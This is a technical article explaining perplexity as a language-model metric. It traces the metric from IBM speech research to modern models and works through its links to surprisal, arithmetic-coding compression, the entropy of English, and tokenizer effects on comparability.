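# Perplexity as a metric for language models: prediction, compression and what a task needs

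## What perplexity is and where it came from

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to each word that could come next. Its perplexity is low when it gives high probabilities to the words that do come next. A model that gave each of those words a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value. Speech researchers at IBM coined the term in the 1970s. Developers of large language models now minimize the logarithm of perplexity during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text.

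A token is the unit that a model reads and predicts. For the IBM group, a token was a word. In current systems, it can also be part of a word or a single symbol, and a separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens. The Gradient's tutorial *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* gives the example of "going" split into "go" and "ing". Models predict one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on.

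In principle, the probabilities could come from counting. Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives the example of counting how often "blue" follows "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Even the entire web is too small for reliable counts of this kind, because people keep writing new sentences, so every language model is an approximation. An n-gram model, the standard kind for decades, uses only the last few words. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the two before it. Today's neural networks use many thousands of earlier tokens. Perplexity applies to both kinds of model because its calculation uses only the probabilities.

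### From probabilities to perplexity

Take a text of four tokens, and a model that gave each of them the following probability just before it appeared.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Second | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Third | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Fourth | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The last column holds the surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Writing q for the model's probabilities and xₜ for the token at position t:

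surprisal at t = −log₂ q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Probabilities multiply along a text, so their logarithms add. The four probabilities multiply to 1/256, and the four surprisals add up to 8 bits, because 256 is 2 to the 8th power.

The log-loss is the average surprisal over the text. It also goes by the names cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity.

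log-loss = (sum of the surprisals) / (number of tokens) = 8/4 = 2 bits

Perplexity undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = 2^(log-loss) = 2² = 4

Many programs use natural logarithms instead. The log-loss of the example is then 1.386, and e^1.386 is again 4, so the choice of base changes the log-loss but not the perplexity. Brown, deSouza and colleagues (1992) defined perplexity without logarithms in *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, as the reciprocal of the geometric average of the model's probabilities for the words that occurred. In the example, the geometric average is the fourth root of 1/256, or 1/4, and its reciprocal is 4.

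A geometric average is zero if any factor is zero, so a single word with probability zero makes the perplexity infinite, as *Formal definition*, a page of the EAGLES handbook (1997) on spoken-language systems, points out. This was a common problem for n-gram models. Brown and colleagues had counts from about 366 million words of English, yet they estimated that 14.7% of the three-word sequences in a fresh sample would be new. A trigram model built on raw counts would have given about one word in seven a probability of zero. They used the standard remedy, which was to blend the trigram counts with counts of pairs and single words so that every word in the vocabulary had a probability above zero.

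One more quantity belongs with these. Surprisal needs the token that came next. Predictive entropy is the surprisal that a model expects at a position before it sees that token, and it depends only on how the model has spread its probability over the candidates:

predictive entropy at t = −Σ q(x | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) log₂ q(x | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over all candidate tokens x

Suppose that at the third position of the example the model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to four candidate tokens. Their surprisals would be 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Weighting each surprisal by its probability gives the predictive entropy, 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. The actual token was one of the two least likely, so its surprisal was 3 bits, higher than the predictive entropy. Over a long text, average surprisal and average predictive entropy agree if the model's probabilities match the true ones. An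 overconfident model has low predictive entropy, and its average surprisal is higher than that entropy.

### A measure for speech recognition

IBM's speech group started in early 1972, and Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist on leave from Cornell, took it over at the end of that summer. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), a lecture he gave on receiving a lifetime award, Jelinek says IBM entered the field partly because it feared that computers would become powerful enough for every existing need and its business would disappear. IBM expected speech recognition to use a lot of computing.

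The group treated speech recognition as decoding a noisy signal. Given a recording A, the recogniser looks for the word string W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W). The first factor is the probability that those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that someone would say those words at all. The group called the second factor the language model, a term that Jelinek also credits to IBM.

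Its first sentences came from an artificial grammar, a network of states with a list of words on each path from one state to the next. A random walk through the network, with all choices equally likely, produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Other laboratories, funded by the US defence research agency ARPA, used their own grammars. Comparing recognisers across these grammars required a measure of each grammar's difficulty, since a recogniser could have a low error rate because its grammar was easy. Vocabulary size was an obvious candidate. The ARPA participants used a "branching factor", the arithmetic mean of the number of ways out of a state, which Jelinek still called a "false measure" more than thirty years later.

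The IBM group made its case in 1977 in a short abstract for the Acoustical Society of America, *Perplexity—a measure of the difficulty of speech recognition tasks*. Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker (1977) reported counterexamples to vocabulary size and to two versions of the branching factor, static and dynamic, and proposed perplexity as a better count of "equivalent choice". Three tasks of the time show how far the measures come apart:

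| Task | Vocabulary size | Dynamic branching factor | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 |
| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
| CMU-AIX05 | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 |

AIX05, a task from Carnegie Mellon University, has a lower perplexity than Raleigh, although its vocabulary is four times as large and its branching factor almost five times as large. Either of those measures would suggest that AIX05 is much harder. Lasers and AIX05 have nearly the same vocabulary size, but their perplexities differ by a factor of more than three. The branching factor of Lasers equals its vocabulary size, so it adds no information.

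In a grammar of two-word sentences where the first word is always the same and the second can be any of 99, the branching factor is the mean of 1 and 99, which is 50. But 50 choices at each position would allow 2,500 sentences, and this grammar allows only 99. The geometric mean, about 9.95, gives the correct count, since 9.95 × 9.95 is about 99. If the 99 words are equally likely, 9.95 is also the perplexity.

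A second problem with counting branches is that it treats a likely word and a very unlikely one alike. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 words, one of which turns up 99% of the time while the other 999 share the rest equally. The vocabulary size and the branching factor are both 1,000, but the perplexity is about 1.13. Early recognisers such as Harpy and Hearsay came close to such cases. According to the EAGLES handbook, they had vocabularies of around 1,000 words but grammars so tight that their task was easier than recognising spoken digits.

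Some grammars specify which sentences are legal but give no probabilities. According to the abstract, perplexity can still be computed for any finite-state grammar of this kind, using the probabilities that maximize its entropy. The result describes the hardest version of the task that the grammar permits.

According to the 1977 abstract, perplexity "too has certain weaknesses". One, described in Jelinek's lecture, is that it ignores how similar words sound. Ten equally likely words have a perplexity of 10 whether or not they rhyme, but a recogniser will confuse rhyming words far more often. In a later table of speech tasks, ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity*, recognisers got 8% of the words wrong on a task of spoken letters and digits, with 36 words and a perplexity of 36, and only 4% on an airline-information task with 1,800 words and a perplexity of 12. Perplexity, unlike vocabulary size,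 ranks these two tasks correctly by error rate. But conversational speech has a higher error rate than sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* (30% against 15%) despite its lower perplexity (100 to 150 against 200 to 250). ISIP attributes errors mainly to likely, interchangeable words that sound alike. People also speak less clearly in conversation than when reading aloud, which perplexity doesn't measure.

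### From the task to the model

The probabilities in an artificial grammar are known exactly because the experimenters chose them. The grammar's perplexity is 2 raised to the power of its true entropy, and depends only on the grammar. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so when the IBM group moved from artificial grammars to the company's internal correspondence (in 1978 "or so", by Jelinek's recollection), it had to estimate a language model from text, and settled on trigrams. Every perplexity it computed from then on depended on both the text and the model.

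The wording of the group's own reports reflects the change. Around 1980 Bahl and colleagues described a recogniser for sentences from laser patents, limited to the 1,000 most common words, and wrote that "our model of the task language has a perplexity of 24.1 words". They still used the figure to show readers how hard the task was, but the perplexity was now a property of the model, so a better model of the same patents would have had a lower one.

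A later benchmark, Resource Management, shows how much lower. Its 997-word vocabulary covers questions about ships and ports. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Language Modelling* reproduces results from 1988 for two language models on it. One listed which words may follow which and had a perplexity of about 60. The other gave a probability to each pair of words and had a perplexity of about 20. The recogniser's error rate was 6.3% with the first, 4.2% with the second and 29.4% with no language model. The task was the same in every run, but ISIP's table lists Resource Management as a task with a perplexity of 60, which is the perplexity of the cruder model.

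Perplexity has two separate uses, which Ueberla (1997) lists in *Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models*: judging the quality of a language model and judging the difficulty of a recognition task. The same formula works for both because, as Rosenfeld (2000) explains in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, perplexity depends on both the language and the model. Researchers can therefore compare models by testing them on the same text, or compare texts by testing the same model on each. For example, the perplexity of a model trained on Dow Jones newswire doubled on Associated Press newswire from the same period, although the two are very similar to a human reader.

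On a long enough text, a model's log-loss cannot fall below the entropy of the source that produced the text, and the gap between them is the model's inaccuracy. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) used this in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* to bound the entropy of English from above. A perplexity measured on natural text therefore always reflects both the unpredictability of the text, which no model could remove, and the model's own inaccuracy. The score alone is not enough to tell how much each contributes.

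Perplexity came to be used for comparing language models in large part because the alternative was slow and expensive. A language model was one component among several, so a proper comparison meant building each model into a complete speech recogniser or translator and counting the mistakes. The result might not carry over to other tasks, since the better model for speech could be the worse one for translation. Brown, deSouza and colleagues gave these reasons for wanting a measure that needs only the model and a text. They added that the text should be representative of what the model is for, and that it should be long if the differences between models are small.

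The test text must also be held out, meaning kept out of training. Otherwise a model could give probability 1 to each word of the test and reach a perplexity of 1 without having learned any English. Rosenfeld (1996), in *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling*, therefore judged a model by its cross-entropy on "hitherto unseen text", and noted that researchers often reported perplexity instead.

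When the text is held fixed, perplexity can also show where the useful information lies. Rosenfeld describes an experiment on the million-word Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose from 1961, in which each model predicted a word from just one earlier word. The perplexity was 83 when that was the word immediately before, 119 when it was two places back and 139 when it was five places back. Beyond that it hardly changed, and the control, a word a thousand places back, gave 141. (These figures are for the training text itself, which suited a comparison between distances but would make a model look too good in a comparison with other models.) Most of the information a single earlier word can provide is evidently in the last four or five words, with a little spread over everything before them.

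In 2000 Rosenfeld called perplexity the preferred metric for building language models, although in some known cases a lower perplexity had not reduced recognition errors. In 2014 the language researcher Hal Daumé called it the "de facto standard" and complained in *Perplexity versus error rate for language modeling* that this excludes any model that doesn't output probabilities. A program that only names its best guess or ranks the candidates has no perplexity, so it can't be compared with other models this way, however good its guesses are.

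### Reading the number as a count of choices

A perplexity of k means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as if the model had faced k equally likely choices at every token. In the four-token example k is 4, and a model that spread its probability evenly over four candidates each time would also score 4. In 2000 Rosenfeld called perplexity the geometric average branching factor, which connects it to the quantity that the ARPA projects had tried to measure.

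A model's chance of guessing the next word is often much higher than 1 in k, where k is its perplexity. Brown, deSouza and colleagues measured a perplexity of 244 on the Brown Corpus with their trigram model, and 1 in 244 is about 0.4%. But about 7% of the words in that corpus are "the", so guessing "the" every time would be right about seventeen times as often as that, and a trigram model can do considerably better.

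Daumé measured the perplexity and accuracy of a 5-gram model trained on 48,000 sentences of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1,208. Its perplexity was 236.4, and the word it rated most probable was correct 24.8% of the time. The perplexity calculation skipped the 2.5% of words outside the vocabulary, while the accuracy test counted them as errors, so the true gap between the two figures is slightly wider.

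This happens because perplexity is computed from the average log probability of the words in the text, whether or not they were the model's top guesses, and very improbable words raise it sharply. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to a quarter of the words in a text and 1 in 1,250 to each of the others. It guesses at least a quarter of the words correctly, but its perplexity is about 239, close to what Daumé found.

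If a model's probabilities match the true ones, its most likely candidate is correct at least 1/k of the time. Predictive entropy is an average of the candidates' surprisals, and the most likely candidate has the lowest surprisal, so its probability is at least 2^(−entropy). At the third position of the four-token example, the entropy was 1.75 bits. This is equivalent to 3.4 equally likely choices, or a 30% chance of guessing correctly, while the most likely candidate had a probability of one half. The rate of correct guesses equals 1/k only when the candidates are equally likely, as with a fair die.

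Unlike the faces of a fair die, the words in ordinary text are not equally likely. Daumé's model was wrong mostly because it kept predicting common tokens. Of its wrong predictions, 14,722 were commas, far more than were full stops or "the". Daumé then limited the model's predictions to the words in each test sentence, which cut its choices from 43,000 to about twenty. The error rate fell only from 75.2% to 66.8%, because most sentences contain a comma and a "the", and the model kept predicting them.

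## Why a model's log-loss is the length of a compressed file

The surprisals in the four-token example add up to 8 bits, and these are the same bits that make up a computer file. A program that has the model can store the text in 8 bits, and another program with the same model can recover it exactly. A text of any length can be compressed to a file less than two bits longer than its total surprisal. A model's log-loss is therefore the size of the compressed file per token.

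### Why a token of probability p costs −log₂ p bits

A lossless code replaces each token with a string of zeros and ones from which a reader can recover the token. If the strings follow one another without gaps, no string may be the beginning of another, so that the reader can tell where each one ends. Under this rule, once one token has the string 0, every other string must start with 1, so a one-bit string uses up half of the available strings. A two-bit string uses up a quarter, and a string of k bits uses up 2^−k. These shares cannot add up to more than 1.

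Probabilities also add up to 1, so it is natural to give each token a share equal to its probability. A token of probability p then gets a string of k bits, where 2^−k = p. This makes k equal to −log₂ p, the token's surprisal. At the third position of the example, the candidates had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly the right lengths. Their average length is 1.75 bits, which is the predictive entropy at that position. Four two-bit strings would also work, but their average length would be 2 bits. According to the source coding theorem of 1948, no lossless code has an average length below the entropy.

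Each string must be a whole number of bits long, which a token's surprisal usually isn't. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a surprisal of 0.0145 bits, but its string needs at least one bit, about seventy times as much. A code that gives each token its own string therefore wastes most of the space it uses for tokens like this. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids the waste by encoding the whole text as a single string.

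### Arithmetic coding on the four-token text

The encoder represents a text as an interval between 0 and 1. It starts with the full range and divides it among the candidates for the first token, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice of the token that actually comes first, divides that slice among the candidates for the second token, and so on to the end of the text. The slices can be in any order, as long as the encoder and decoder use the same one. Suppose that in the example, the first token has the lower half of the range, the second token has the second quarter of the slice being divided, the third has the third of four slices (after those of 1/2 and 1/4), and the fourth again has the second quarter.

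| Token | Probability | Interval after this token | Width | Bits settled so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0 to 128/256 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second | 1/4 | 32/256 to 64/256 | 1/8 | 001 |
| Third | 1/8 | 56/256 to 60/256 | 1/64 | 001110 |
| Fourth | 1/4 | 57/256 to 58/256 | 1/256 | 00111001 |

The final width, 1/256, is the product of the four probabilities, which is the probability of the text. The numbers from 57/256 up to 58/256 are exactly those whose binary digits after the point begin 00111001, so these eight bits identify the interval and therefore the text. The four tokens added 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which are their surprisals.

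The fit is exact here because every probability is a power of two. In general the final interval does not line up with the binary digits, and the encoder has to find a binary slice that lies inside it. A slice with k digits has a width of 2^−k, and an interval at least twice that wide always contains a whole slice, wherever the interval begins. A text of probability P therefore never needs more than this:

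file length ≤ ⌈−log₂ P⌉ + 1 bits

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, so the overhead is always less than two bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the code reaches the maximum length. It encodes the four letters AIXI with a model whose final interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341. The surprisal is about 5.7 bits, and the code, 0101010, has seven. The overhead applies once to the whole text, so it stays below two bits even for a million tokens. Computers also round the interval's endpoints, but the loss is negligible with 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

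The decoder starts with the string 00111001, which stands for 57/256, or about 0.223. It runs the model with no preceding text and divides the range from 0 to 1 into the same slices the encoder used. Since 0.223 lies in the lower half, the decoder outputs the token assigned to that half. It then gives that token to the model, divides the lower half according to the new probabilities, and finds 0.223 in the second quarter of that half, which gives the second token. Two more rounds recover the rest. The file also needs an end-of-text token or a token count, so that the decoder stops in the right place. It contains no probabilities, because the decoder recomputes them.

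A compressor can also be used to predict text. A program such as gzip doesn't output probabilities, but if adding a letter to a text makes the compressed file k bits longer, that letter has an implied probability proportional to 2^−k. Delétang and colleagues used these probabilities to make gzip continue a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords. It produced mostly gibberish, while Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, continued the same passage with grammatical sentences about peers.

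### Bits no predictor can save and bits a wrong model wastes

So far the model's probabilities have been the only ones in play. Suppose now that a source produces tokens with true probabilities p, while the coder uses a model's probabilities q. A token x turns up with probability p(x) and costs −log₂ q(x) bits, so the expected cost per token is −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x). Adding and subtracting log₂ p(x) inside the sum splits it in two:

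−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

expected log-loss = entropy of the source + Kullback-Leibler divergence

The entropy is the average number of bits a coder needs when it uses the true probabilities, and no predictor can reduce it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits the coder needs when it uses the wrong probabilities. The divergence is never negative, because the average of the logarithms of a set of numbers never exceeds the logarithm of the numbers' average. The negative of the divergence is the average of log₂ [q(x)/p(x)], so it cannot exceed log₂ Σ q(x), which is at most log₂ 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only when q and p are the same.

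In the third position, the model's probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the source picks the four candidates equally often, its entropy is 2 bits. The model's expected code length is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits, so the divergence is 0.25 bits. The entropy and divergence add in bits, but their contributions to perplexity multiply, so the model's errors raise perplexity from 4 to 4 × 1.19 = 4.76, equivalent to a choice among 4.76 equally likely candidates.

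Better training can reduce only the divergence. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot answers losslessly with a language model, then did so again after adding a small set of extra weights trained on answers of the same kind. The extra weights cut the size of the compressed files by about half. The answers and their source were the same both times, so the saving came entirely from a smaller divergence.

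### How many bits English needs

Splitting a measured log-loss into its two parts requires the entropy of the source. The first serious estimate for English used people as predictors. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, reasoned in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) that anyone who speaks a language knows an enormous amount about its statistics. He had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, counting the space as a 27th letter, and told the subject the correct letter after each mistake. In one passage of 129 letters, the subject guessed 89 correctly. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables.

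Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash in place of every letter the subject had guessed correctly. This "reduced text" holds all the information in the original, because an "identical twin" of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same places, could restore the passage by replacing each dash with their own guess. The decoder in arithmetic coding works the same way, with a model in place of the twin.

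To get a number, Shannon let the subject keep guessing until the letter was right and recorded how many guesses it took. The passages came from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. If qᵢ is the fraction of letters that took i guesses, the entropy per letter lies between two limits:

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

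The upper limit is the average number of bits per letter needed to store the list of guess numbers, using only how often each number occurs. The text can be restored from this list, so its entropy cannot be higher than that limit. The lower limit is the smallest entropy that could produce those guess numbers, which would occur if the possible letters in each context were equally likely. With 100 letters of context, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. With no context, the upper limit was 4.03 bits, compared with 4.75 bits for 27 equally likely symbols.

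These figures are rough. The upper limit ought to fall steadily as the subject sees more text, but it went from 2.2 bits with five letters of context to 2.8 with six and 1.8 with seven. Shannon had also proved the lower limit only for an ideal guesser, though he thought it was loose enough to more than offset human mistakes. The wide range became a problem once models scored inside it. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* cites a 1996 model at 1.22 bits per character and concludes that the uncertainty "lies not in the models, but in the human benchmark". A score of 1.22 could be close to the true entropy or twice the true entropy.

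For their 1992 bound, Brown and colleagues in IBM's speech group replaced the human subject with a trigram model. They trained it on 583 million words from 18 sources, including news agencies, the proceedings of the Canadian parliament and IBM's office mail, and tested it on the roughly 6 million characters of the Brown Corpus. A valid bound on the entropy of printed English needs a probability for every possible string of characters, which a plain trigram model over words can't supply. Their model first predicted a token from a vocabulary of 293,181, then its spelling, its capitals and the spacing before it. An "unknown" token could have any spelling, so no string had a probability of zero. Predicting the tokens took 1.61 bits per character, spelling out unknown words 0.08, capitals 0.04 and spacing 0.02.

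The total is 1.75 bits per character, which would compress the corpus from 6 megabytes to about 1.3. A code based only on character frequencies needed 4.46 bits per character, and the standard Unix compression program needed 4.43. The resulting upper bound on the entropy of English was well above Shannon's range, partly because the model had to predict 95 printable characters while Shannon's subjects had only 27, and partly because the model was simple. Brown and colleagues wrote that, as linguistics, the trigram idea "seems almost moronic". They also pointed out that such a bound is easy to invalidate. Limiting the model to the characters that occur in the test text would have given a noticeably lower figure, but that figure would no longer have been an upper bound.

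Large language models can use much more context than a trigram model or Shannon's subjects. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) replayed the guessing game with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. With 100 characters of context, their entropy estimates for web text were within Shannon's limits. The estimates kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested, with no sign of levelling off. Estimates for encyclopedia articles followed a similar pattern, while those for poetry were higher and seemed to level off.

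Researchers have long disagreed about whether the entropy per letter of prose also has a floor above zero. Shannon thought his data levelled off at around 100 letters of context. In 1990 Hilberg argued that the same data fit a decline in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of letters of context, which would take the entropy per letter to zero. The language models show a slower decline than Hilberg's. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) found that each doubling of the context in long documents saves some bits, and that the saving shrinks by roughly the same factor each time. They treat the final floor as unknown. Because the entropy of English isn't known, nobody can subtract it from a model's log-loss to find out how many bits come from the model's own errors.

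### The likelihood objection

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)". One can object that pretraining compresses nothing, because it produces no compressed file. Developers adjust a model's weights to make the training text as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximizing the likelihood. On this view, log-loss is just a likelihood on a logarithmic scale, and "compression" is an analogy.

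The same formula measures prediction and compression. A higher product of probabilities means a lower sum of surprisals, and arithmetic coding can produce a file less than two bits longer than that sum. The log-loss therefore gives the file's length in advance, so there is usually no need to run the coder.

The objection is partly right, because decoding a file coded with a language model requires that model, whereas anyone with a small standard program can open a gzip archive. The log-loss is the length of a message to someone who already has the weights.

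Delétang and colleagues ran the coder. They used Chinchilla in three sizes, Llama 2 from Meta, and some very small models of the same general design (Transformers) that they had trained on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. The three main test sets were one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The language models received the images and speech as text characters. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

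| Compressor | Wikipedia | Image patches | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion, weights included | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

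The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. By either set of figures, Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text, compressed images and audio better than the programs designed for them. It did this in pieces of 2,048 bytes, while the conventional programs in the table processed each gigabyte whole. Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, meaning that the model's predictions adapt to patterns in the earlier bytes of each piece.

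The small Transformer's probabilities suited Wikipedia but diverged so far from the actual distributions of pixels and sound that its "compressed" image and audio files were more than twice the size of the originals.

Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so memorization may partly explain its 8.3%. Ryan Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, avoided this problem by testing Alibaba's Qwen3 models on news articles from 2026, published about a year after the models were released. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, needed 0.80 bits per byte of text, compared with 2.47 for zstd and 3.03 for gzip, two conventional compression programs. Memorization is clearly not the only reason for the model's advantage. The same model needed 2.11 bits per byte on *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote largely in a language he invented.

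### Counting the model's own size

The last row of the table adds the size of the weights to the size of the file. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, an absurd price for compressing one. Charging for the decoder is standard practice in compression, and for a good reason. Without the charge, somebody could write a program that contains the whole test text, "compress" the text to nothing, and win every comparison. The full length, which coding theorists call a two-part code, is:

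total length = total surprisal of the text + size of the model

By this measure, the small Transformer does best on Wikipedia. Its weights take up 6.4 megabytes and raise its rate from 17.0% to 17.7%, against 23.0% for LZMA2, the strongest conventional program in the comparison. The Transformer had an advantage, because it was trained on a tenth of the test text. Delétang and colleagues found that each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters take up more space than they save.

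The size of the weights is fixed, however, while the space saved grows with the text. Greene calculated the break-even point for the smallest Qwen3 model, whose weights take up 600 megabytes at one byte per parameter. On news text, the model saves about 1.67 bits per byte compared with zstd, so the saving exceeds the size of the weights after 2.88 gigabytes of news.

Perplexity doesn't count the size of the model. Testing on held-out text still prevents a model from scoring well just by memorizing its training text, however large its weights are. A two-part code counts the bits needed to describe the model as well as the data, so it measures whether the model saves more bits on a given body of data than its own description takes up. Low perplexity on held-out text shows only that the model predicts well, not that its size is justified in this sense.

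### Coding while learning

Prequential coding compresses text with a neural network without ever sending the network's weights. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network, which they can both generate from the same random seed. The sender codes the first batch of text with it, which takes many bits because the network can't yet predict the text well. The receiver decodes the batch. Both then train their copies on that batch in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical, and the sender codes the next batch with the improved network.

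The length of the whole message is the sum of the losses on all the batches, each measured before the network trained on it, plus the length of the small training program. On a graph of loss against training step, the sum of the losses is the area under the curve, while the final loss is only the curve's height at its right-hand end. Suppose two networks both finish at 3 bits per token, but one stays at 10 bits for a million tokens longer before it drops. Their final perplexities are equal, but the slower network's message is 7 million bits longer.

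Learning the proportions of symbols in a text while encoding it takes extra bits. Suppose the text is AAAB, and a learner starts with a count of one for both A and B, updates the counts after each symbol, and predicts each in proportion to its count. It gives the four symbols in the text probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/5. Their product is 1/20, so encoding the text takes 4.3 bits. A fixed model that gave A a probability of 3/4 would need 3.2 bits, which is 1.1 fewer. But the receiver needs the number 3/4 to decode the text, and unless the receiver already has it, sending it takes bits too.

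Delétang and colleagues measured only fixed models. They note that training the model during compression works better when a network has far more parameters than the data would justify, because the parameters no longer count towards the length. But the receiver has to repeat the entire training run to read the file, which would have taken a great deal of computation with their models and makes the method impractical for sending files with any large model. The compressed length is also shorter when a model learns from little data, which the final loss does not show.

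### When two computers disagree about the probabilities

Both ways of coding require the sender and the receiver to compute exactly the same probabilities, but on real hardware they often don't. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. The same model with the same input can therefore give slightly different probabilities on two machines.

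In arithmetic coding, a tiny difference quickly becomes large relative to the interval. An error of one millionth in an endpoint hardly matters while the interval is half a unit wide. After twenty bits, the interval is only about a millionth wide, so the same error makes the decoder pick the wrong slice. The wrong token then becomes part of the context for every later prediction, and the rest of the text is lost.

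In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) compressed 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short excerpts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one MacBook and decompressed them on another with a different chip. Both ran the same version of Meta's Llama 3.1. With ordinary arithmetic coding, none of the files decompressed correctly.

Their remedy is to write each token as a string of bits and round the probability of each bit to one of a few fixed values. A probability close to a rounding boundary might go up on one machine and down on the other, so the encoder adds a helper bit to mark these cases. Helper bits are nearly always zero, so they take little space to store. With coarse enough rounding, all of the files decoded correctly.

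In Adler and Tang's larger tests, the same setting raised the compressed size of Wikipedia articles from 7.0% of the original to 20.9%, three times what the log-loss alone would suggest. This is still much better than the 35.5% achieved by the best conventional program they tried. The setting doesn't affect the log-loss measurement, which involves no decoder. But the file length that log-loss gives assumes a machine that can reproduce its own arithmetic.

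### What a compressor learns first

Seeing training as compression also leads to predictions about what a model learns, and in what order. Storing a regularity in the weights takes bits, and the regularity saves bits each time it comes up in the text. If a fact takes 50 bits to store and saves 10 bits per mention, it has saved as many bits as it takes to store after five mentions. A rule of grammar helps in almost every sentence, so it makes up for its storage almost immediately.

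*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a theory. It starts from a function Kolmogorov introduced in the 1970s, which gives the length of the shortest code for a body of data when the model may not exceed a certain size. As the permitted size grows, the best model should learn syntax first, then widely repeated facts, then rarer ones, and finally noise that is not worth learning.

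To get definite predictions they assume that a sentence is a fact put into words by a set of syntactic rules. The rules are fixed, while new facts keep appearing and a few of them recur far more often than the rest. For N training sentences they derive an upper bound on the divergence, ignoring logarithmic factors:

divergence ≲ (knowledge constant)/N^(1−α) + (syntax constant)/N

The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how the facts are distributed. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much text divides the syntax term by 100 but the knowledge term by only 10. Avoidable error in syntax soon nearly disappears, and most of the avoidable error that remains concerns facts.

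Pan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on facts about individuals, some of whom came up far more often than others. They sorted the facts into four groups by frequency. As model size increased, the loss fell first on the most frequent group and only later on the rarer ones. Each model also had a frequency threshold below which it gave wrong answers, even about facts that appeared many times in its training data.

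This is good evidence for learning by frequency, but the dataset was built to have the structure that the theory assumes, and ordinary text does not come sorted into syntax and facts. Scheibner and colleagues followed how well a model of 1.7 billion parameters used contexts of different lengths as it trained on ordinary web text. Its code length soon came close to its final value with short contexts but improved much more slowly with long ones. The model was late to learn dependencies between distant parts of a text, which save few bits per character.

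## What makes two perplexity scores comparable

Perplexity is calculated from the average surprisal per token, so two models' perplexities on the same text aren't directly comparable if their tokenizers split it into different numbers of tokens. Compressed file sizes can still be compared, because they depend on the total number of bits. Suppose two models each need 600 bits for a text of 1,000 bytes. If one splits the text into 200 tokens and the other into 300, they average 3 and 2 bits per token, which gives perplexities of 8 and 4 even though both compress the text equally well.

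| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 600 bits | 600 bits |
| Tokens | 200 | 300 |
| Bits per token | 3 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 8 | 4 |
| Bits per byte | 0.6 | 0.6 |

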